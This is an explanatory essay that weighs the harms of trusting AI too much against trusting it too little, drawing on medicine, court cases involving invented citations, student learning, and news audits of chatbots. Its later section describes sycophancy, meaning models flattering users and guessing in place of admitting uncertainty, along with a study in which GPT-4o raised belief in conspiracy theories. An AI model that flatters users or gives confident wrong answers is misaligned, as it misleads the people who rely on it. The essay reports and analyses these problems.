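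Health systems can also make either mistake. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to standard mammogram reading or reading supported by AI. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and had 44 percent less reading to do. A screening programme that rejected such a system could miss or delay 1.4 diagnoses per 1,000 women, even if no doctor rejected a correct answer. However, some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. As an example of over-trust, hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's model for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms.

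### Invented citations in court

The best-known examples of over-reliance come from lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and a federal judge in New York fined them $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped the story would deter other lawyers, but he admits in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that this was naive. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

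Courts have become less forgiving. A judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The Jerusalem Post reported that New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction. At least one US state now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Output from specialised legal research tools still needs checking too. These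 tools hallucinate 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited by UNC Law Library, although newer versions may do better.

The harm to clients varies. Charlotin told AFP that some of these lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But opponents and courts waste time looking for decisions that don't exist, and if a lawyer's mistake ends the case, the client loses everything at stake.

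These records are weak evidence of which mistake lawyers make more often. A false citation stays in a public document, where an opponent can look it up and a judge can punish it. If a lawyer dismisses a chatbot's correct argument and loses, anyone else is unlikely to find out, and courts don't fine lawyers for missing a precedent they would have found by asking a chatbot. The database also undercounts over-reliance because, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it mostly leaves out filings where no court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the 2,184 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

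Medicine has a similar problem. Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have played a part. In principle a patient could also sue a doctor for ignoring a correct recommendation, but would first have to learn that the AI had made one. Hospitals that store the AI's findings beside the doctor's, as in the study of lung clots, are unusual because they keep evidence of both kinds of mistake.

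### Checking in place of trust

The lawyers' failure is hard to excuse because looking up a citation takes a minute or two. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier research showing that people are more likely to over-trust automation when its output is harder to verify. The court cases suggest that easy checking is not enough to prevent over-trust, because people can still skip it.

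Mathematicians can avoid this problem with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. If the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to trust the kernel and check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

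Checking proofs in Lean reduces both over-trust and under-trust, because it exposes bad proofs and removes the reason to reject good ones. Courts could automate part of their own checking by confirming that each cited case exists. Software like Lean can't check whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, because that is a matter of judgement.

### Recruiters and soldiers

Better AI can make people pay less attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI that helped them. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and more often simply picked the candidate the AI recommended. The kidney trial may hint at the same effect. Before seeing the AI's advice, doctors who knew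 it was coming got 25.4 percent of cases right, compared with 37.2 percent for the group without AI, although chance or differences between the groups could also explain this.

In national security, accepting a single wrong AI output can be fatal. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task like the one Kahn and colleagues used with the West Point cadets. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly against its advice, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, so we can infer little about trained operators from their error rates. Arms-control advocates worry about AI-assisted targeting because the usual safeguard is a human who approves each target,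 and that human may come to approve whatever the system proposes. Rejecting a correct warning can also get people killed if the aircraft is hostile, but nobody can undo a strike on civilians.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

Counting individual decisions leaves out the effect on people's abilities. Handing mental work over to a tool is called cognitive offloading, and people may get worse at the work they hand over.

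The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was partly to blame.

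The main objections Sánchez lists are that nobody randomised the doctors or patients, that the two periods were short, and that the patient mix or the season may have changed between them. Other researchers read the longer-term evidence differently. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

Even if the fall is real, it has to be weighed against the gain when the AI is switched on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If those gains and the six-point loss both applied at the same hospital, doctors would find more adenomas overall as long as they used the AI in more than about 30 to 40 percent of procedures. This estimate is rough because the trials took place elsewhere and most of the extra growths found were small.

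Students who rely on AI may never acquire a skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints written with teachers' input, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but its users then scored 17 percent lower than the students without AI on an exam taken without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users scored about the same on the exam as the students without AI.

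The hint-giving version shows that the harm depends on how the chatbot works. The exam came soon after the practice, so it doesn't measure how long the harm lasts. Some people would say that an exam without AI tests the wrong thing if students will always have AI. That objection is stronger for routine calculation than for the skills people need to notice when the AI is wrong.

Loss of skill is hard to classify as a harm of either over-trust or under-trust. The Polish doctors may have lost some of their ability while using an AI that was mostly helping them, so even appropriate reliance could erode skill. The loss counts against over-reliance when it leads people to accept wrong answers they would once have caught.

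## What each mistake costs public knowledge

A doctor who trusts a bad diagnosis may learn of the mistake when the patient gets worse. Someone who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about an election or a vaccine may never discover the mistake, and may repeat the answer to friends or vote based on it. Someone who dismisses a right answer may also never discover the mistake.

Several researchers argue that distrust damages public knowledge more than gullibility does. Most of their evidence concerns trust in news, and some concerns disinformation that propagandists make with AI. Applying their conclusion to trust in chatbots' answers is an inference, which is safe only if chatbots are about as accurate as the news.

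### Why some researchers worry more about distrust

The philosopher Dan Williams argued in 2024 that fears of AI-made disinformation in Western democracies are greatly overstated. On his account, people are hard to persuade because they dismiss claims that clash with what they already believe, choose what to read, and soon drop a new belief if the sources they trust don't confirm it. Most people who follow the news follow mainstream outlets. The minority who seek out disinformation mostly distrust institutions already, so it tends to confirm their views more than change them.

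In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) similarly conclude that a larger supply of misinformation shouldn't matter much, because it was already plentiful and free before generative AI and the average internet user still consumes very little of it. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. But they largely set aside the false answers that chatbots give by accident, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and endanger society. Their paper therefore provides evidence about propaganda, but little about whether people should believe chatbots.

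In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) disputes the idea that persuasion is hard, arguing that language models can shape political attitudes just by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion by chatbots on nearly 77,000 people. The chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. This weakens Williams's first point, at least for people willing to talk with a chatbot, but doesn't affect his point about who seeks out disinformation.

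The best evidence that people doubt too much comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 papers covering about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so on average they erred towards doubt. In such experiments, half the headlines are often false, a far higher share than most people see in daily life, which may make participants warier than usual.

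### A simulation of believing and doubting the news

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, calculated what this doubt costs. They simulated 1,000 people coming across news items and scored the result per 100 items:

Score = reliable items accepted − misinformation accepted

Based on earlier studies, they assumed that 5 percent of the news people see is misinformation, and that people accept 30 percent of the misinformation and 60 percent of the reliable news. Out of 100 items, people accept 57 of the 95 reliable ones and 1.5 of the 5 that are misinformation. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of 55.5.

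If people stopped accepting misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5 points. Each extra percentage point of acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95 points, so a rise of about 1.6 percentage points would have the same effect. (The paper's text gives one percentage point, but its formula gives 1.6.) Even if people accepted 90 percent of misinformation, raising acceptance of reliable news by less than five percentage points would match the gain from reducing acceptance of misinformation to zero.

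A perfect score would be 95, and 38 of the 39.5 missing points come from reliable news that people reject. Accepting an item of misinformation would have to be about 25 times as harmful as rejecting a reliable item for the two mistakes to do equal harm overall. Acerbi and colleagues think such an imbalance is unlikely. They argue that a reliable report could counter any piece of misinformation, and that believing the report would do as much good as believing the misinformation does harm, but this holds only if people come across the report.

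The assumptions also favour the conclusion. The 5 percent figure counts news from sources that regularly publish false or misleading stories, and leaves out group chats, memes and people's own posts. The Pulitzer Center notes that the measured share of misinformation depends heavily on the definition, and that outright fabricated news makes up only 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. The 60 percent figure comes from experiments in which people judge whether headlines are accurate, but they may be more likely to believe a report from a newspaper they chose to read. Rejecting a true story about a celebrity also does them almost no harm. Still, the gap is so large that moderate changes to these numbers wouldn't close it.

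### How often chatbots get the news wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest audits of AI answers about news, which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as a link that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31 percent. Twenty percent had significant problems with accuracy.

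That 20 percent is the closest the audit comes to an error rate, although an answer that misquotes a politician can be right about everything else. Acerbi and colleagues did not apply their formula to AI, but doing so is easy. Suppose 20 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong and people accept 60 percent of those, roughly as the car buyers did. Out of 100 answers, people would accept 12 wrong ones, and rejecting them all would add 12 points to the score. Raising the acceptance rate for right answers by one percentage point would add only 0.8 points, so that rate would have to rise by 15 percentage points to match. The table gives the matching rise for other error rates.

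| Share of answers that are wrong | If people accept 30% of wrong answers | If they accept 60% | If they accept 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 3.3 points | 6.7 points | 8.9 points |
| 20% | 7.5 points | 15 points | 20 points |

A 15-point rise may not be possible, because the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot already followed 93 percent of its right answers, leaving only 7 points to gain. People reject much of the news even though most of it is reliable, but they may accept nearly everything from a chatbot they have chosen to consult. The harm they suffer would then depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

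Error rates vary widely between news questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Answers were worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mix fact with opinion, and people may have particular reason to ask about those.

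The audit used models from May and June 2025, and chatbots were already improving. In the BBC's part of the tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent in about six months. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published a test of 30 questions built on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot spotted the false premise in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. People often see those summaries without asking for them.

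For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics, and many of their answers were accurate. But some of the answers presented outdated figures as current, or rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A person claiming a benefit could lose money by believing such an answer, and would have little reason to suspect it.

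The NPR test suggests that error rates alone don't show how much harm distrust does. Someone who rejects a chatbot's answer usually gets an answer elsewhere, so the harm depends on how good the alternative is. Turning to a specialist reporter may improve a person's beliefs, while turning to a search engine or a social media feed may make them worse.

Chatbots' mistakes can also make people trust the news less. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. When the audit came out, Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, said that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", as DW reported. In one version of Acerbi and colleagues' simulation, people who accepted misinformation then rejected more reliable news, and most of the loss came from those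 rejections. If AI errors have the same effect, some of the harm from inaccurate chatbots will be distrust of accurate journalists.

### Could chatbots move people towards expert opinion?

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026), Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models shift it back because their answers lean heavily on expert opinion. The journalist Dylan Matthews similarly argues in *Pro-social media* that the models converge on one view of reality and give that view even to audiences who don't want to hear it. If Williams and Matthews are right, people who refuse to use chatbots or ignore their answers miss a useful correction.

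Williams argues that AI companies have an economic incentive to make their models accurate, because they hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would damage the product and expose them to lawsuits (quoted at length in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of the models. He also expects the effect on politics to be modest, since most people pay little attention to politics and other forces matter more.

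*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the strongest experimental support. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed either to change their minds about the theory or to discuss an unrelated topic. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99 percent of them true.

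This result suggests that people who distrust institutions can still be persuaded. It also shows how under-reliance can do harm, because anyone who had refused to listen would have kept a stronger false belief than those who did listen. A follow-up by Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the evidence in the replies seems to matter more than any special trust in machines.

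A second follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), is less comforting. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies. Chatbots can evidently persuade people in either direction, so the case for listening to them depends on Williams's premise that companies build them to be accurate.

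### Fluent mistakes

Before Pritchard complained that generative AI is indifferent to truth, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training data, without reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves. We are used to text written by people who are trying to tell us something, so we assume a fluent answer has a knowledgeable author.

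The warning about readers doesn't depend on the claim that models have no understanding, which many researchers dispute and which is much harder to apply to today's models than to those of 2021. When a person answers a technical question smoothly and in detail, the answer is some evidence that they know the subject. A chatbot can answer just as smoothly when it is wrong, so its smoothness is much weaker evidence. Liao and Sundar (2026) found that a conversational style made false health advice more credible, which suggests that the way chatbots talk can itself cause over-reliance.

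In the EBU audit, Gemini was asked in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It replied that none had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A user who believed this answer would have given up a true belief for a false one. The assistants declined only 0.5 percent of the audit's questions. According to the International AI Safety Report, excerpted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, even leading models in early 2026 still gave "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

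### Millions of people with the same mistake

Errors do more damage to public knowledge when everyone makes the same one. If 1,000 people each have an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly and they judge independently, the majority will almost always be right. If they all copy one chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time, they will all be wrong on one question in five, and nobody in the group will be able to correct the others.

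Using several chatbots helps less than it might seem, because their mistakes overlap. In late May 2025, several weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told the EBU's testers that Francis was pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one large dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

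Williams, as quoted by Hvylya, acknowledges that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might make society's views less diverse. When experts are wrong, people who distrust chatbots help everyone by keeping other ideas in circulation. Roper worries more about who controls the models, since a few companies decide what the models output and have little interest in challenging the powerful. But a company can also correct a shared mistake for all its users at once, which no one can do for a rumour.

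### Are chatbots built to be accurate?

AI companies also want people to enjoy using their products, and people enjoy being agreed with. As a result, models tend to tell users what they want to hear. This tendency, called sycophancy, is the most serious challenge to Williams's premise. Sharma and colleagues, many of them Anthropic researchers, found it in all five AI assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They attributed it partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

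In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI researchers have also written, in work that the EBU audit cites, that standard training and testing reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. Commercial pressure therefore pushes towards accuracy in some respects and away from it in others.

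Sycophancy also limits how far Costello's first experiment applies to everyday use, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the participant. A believer at home is more likely to ask a leading question, and a sycophantic model may then supply reasons to go on believing. The EBU's toolkit for developers lists sycophancy as one way assistants respond too much to a question's wording. Matthews's observation that models keep to the facts with unwilling audiences suggests that the problem is milder for well-documented public events than for personal matters, which often have no agreed answer.

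Both companies have themselves warned about over-reliance. In the system card for GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI wrote that false answers can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust the models and stop checking. The table above shows a limit to this effect, though. If only 5 percent of answers are wrong and each mistake does equal harm, accepting every wrong answer does no more harm than rejecting about 5 percent of the right ones. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it. These statements show that the companies take the problem seriously, but they aren't evidence that the models behave as intended.

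### Making AI easier to check

A proposal called "AI for epistemics" aims to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by building AI that helps people reason and whose reliability they can check. *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?* (Finnveden, 2024) discusses which parts of that work matter most. Developers could, for example, build a chatbot that states how confident it is and links each claim to the passage that supports it, and they could publish how often its past answers and forecasts were right.

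Links are the most familiar of these tools, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Those who do click may find that the source doesn't support the claim, as the EBU's journalists often did. News has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs, and a second chatbot used as a checker can make the same errors as the first.

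Independent audits require less work from users, because one group can check AI answers and publish the results for everyone. Full Fact plans a series of reports over a year. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has built a benchmark of questions about public services, and its research director, Elena Simperl, wants AI answers to make uncertainty clear and stay close to official sources (ODI). Results broken down by topic would be especially useful, since a chatbot can be excellent on settled facts and poor on this week's news. The institute has released its benchmark openly so outsiders can check the work, but AI companies can also train their models on the questions. Auditors will probably need to keep some questions secret.
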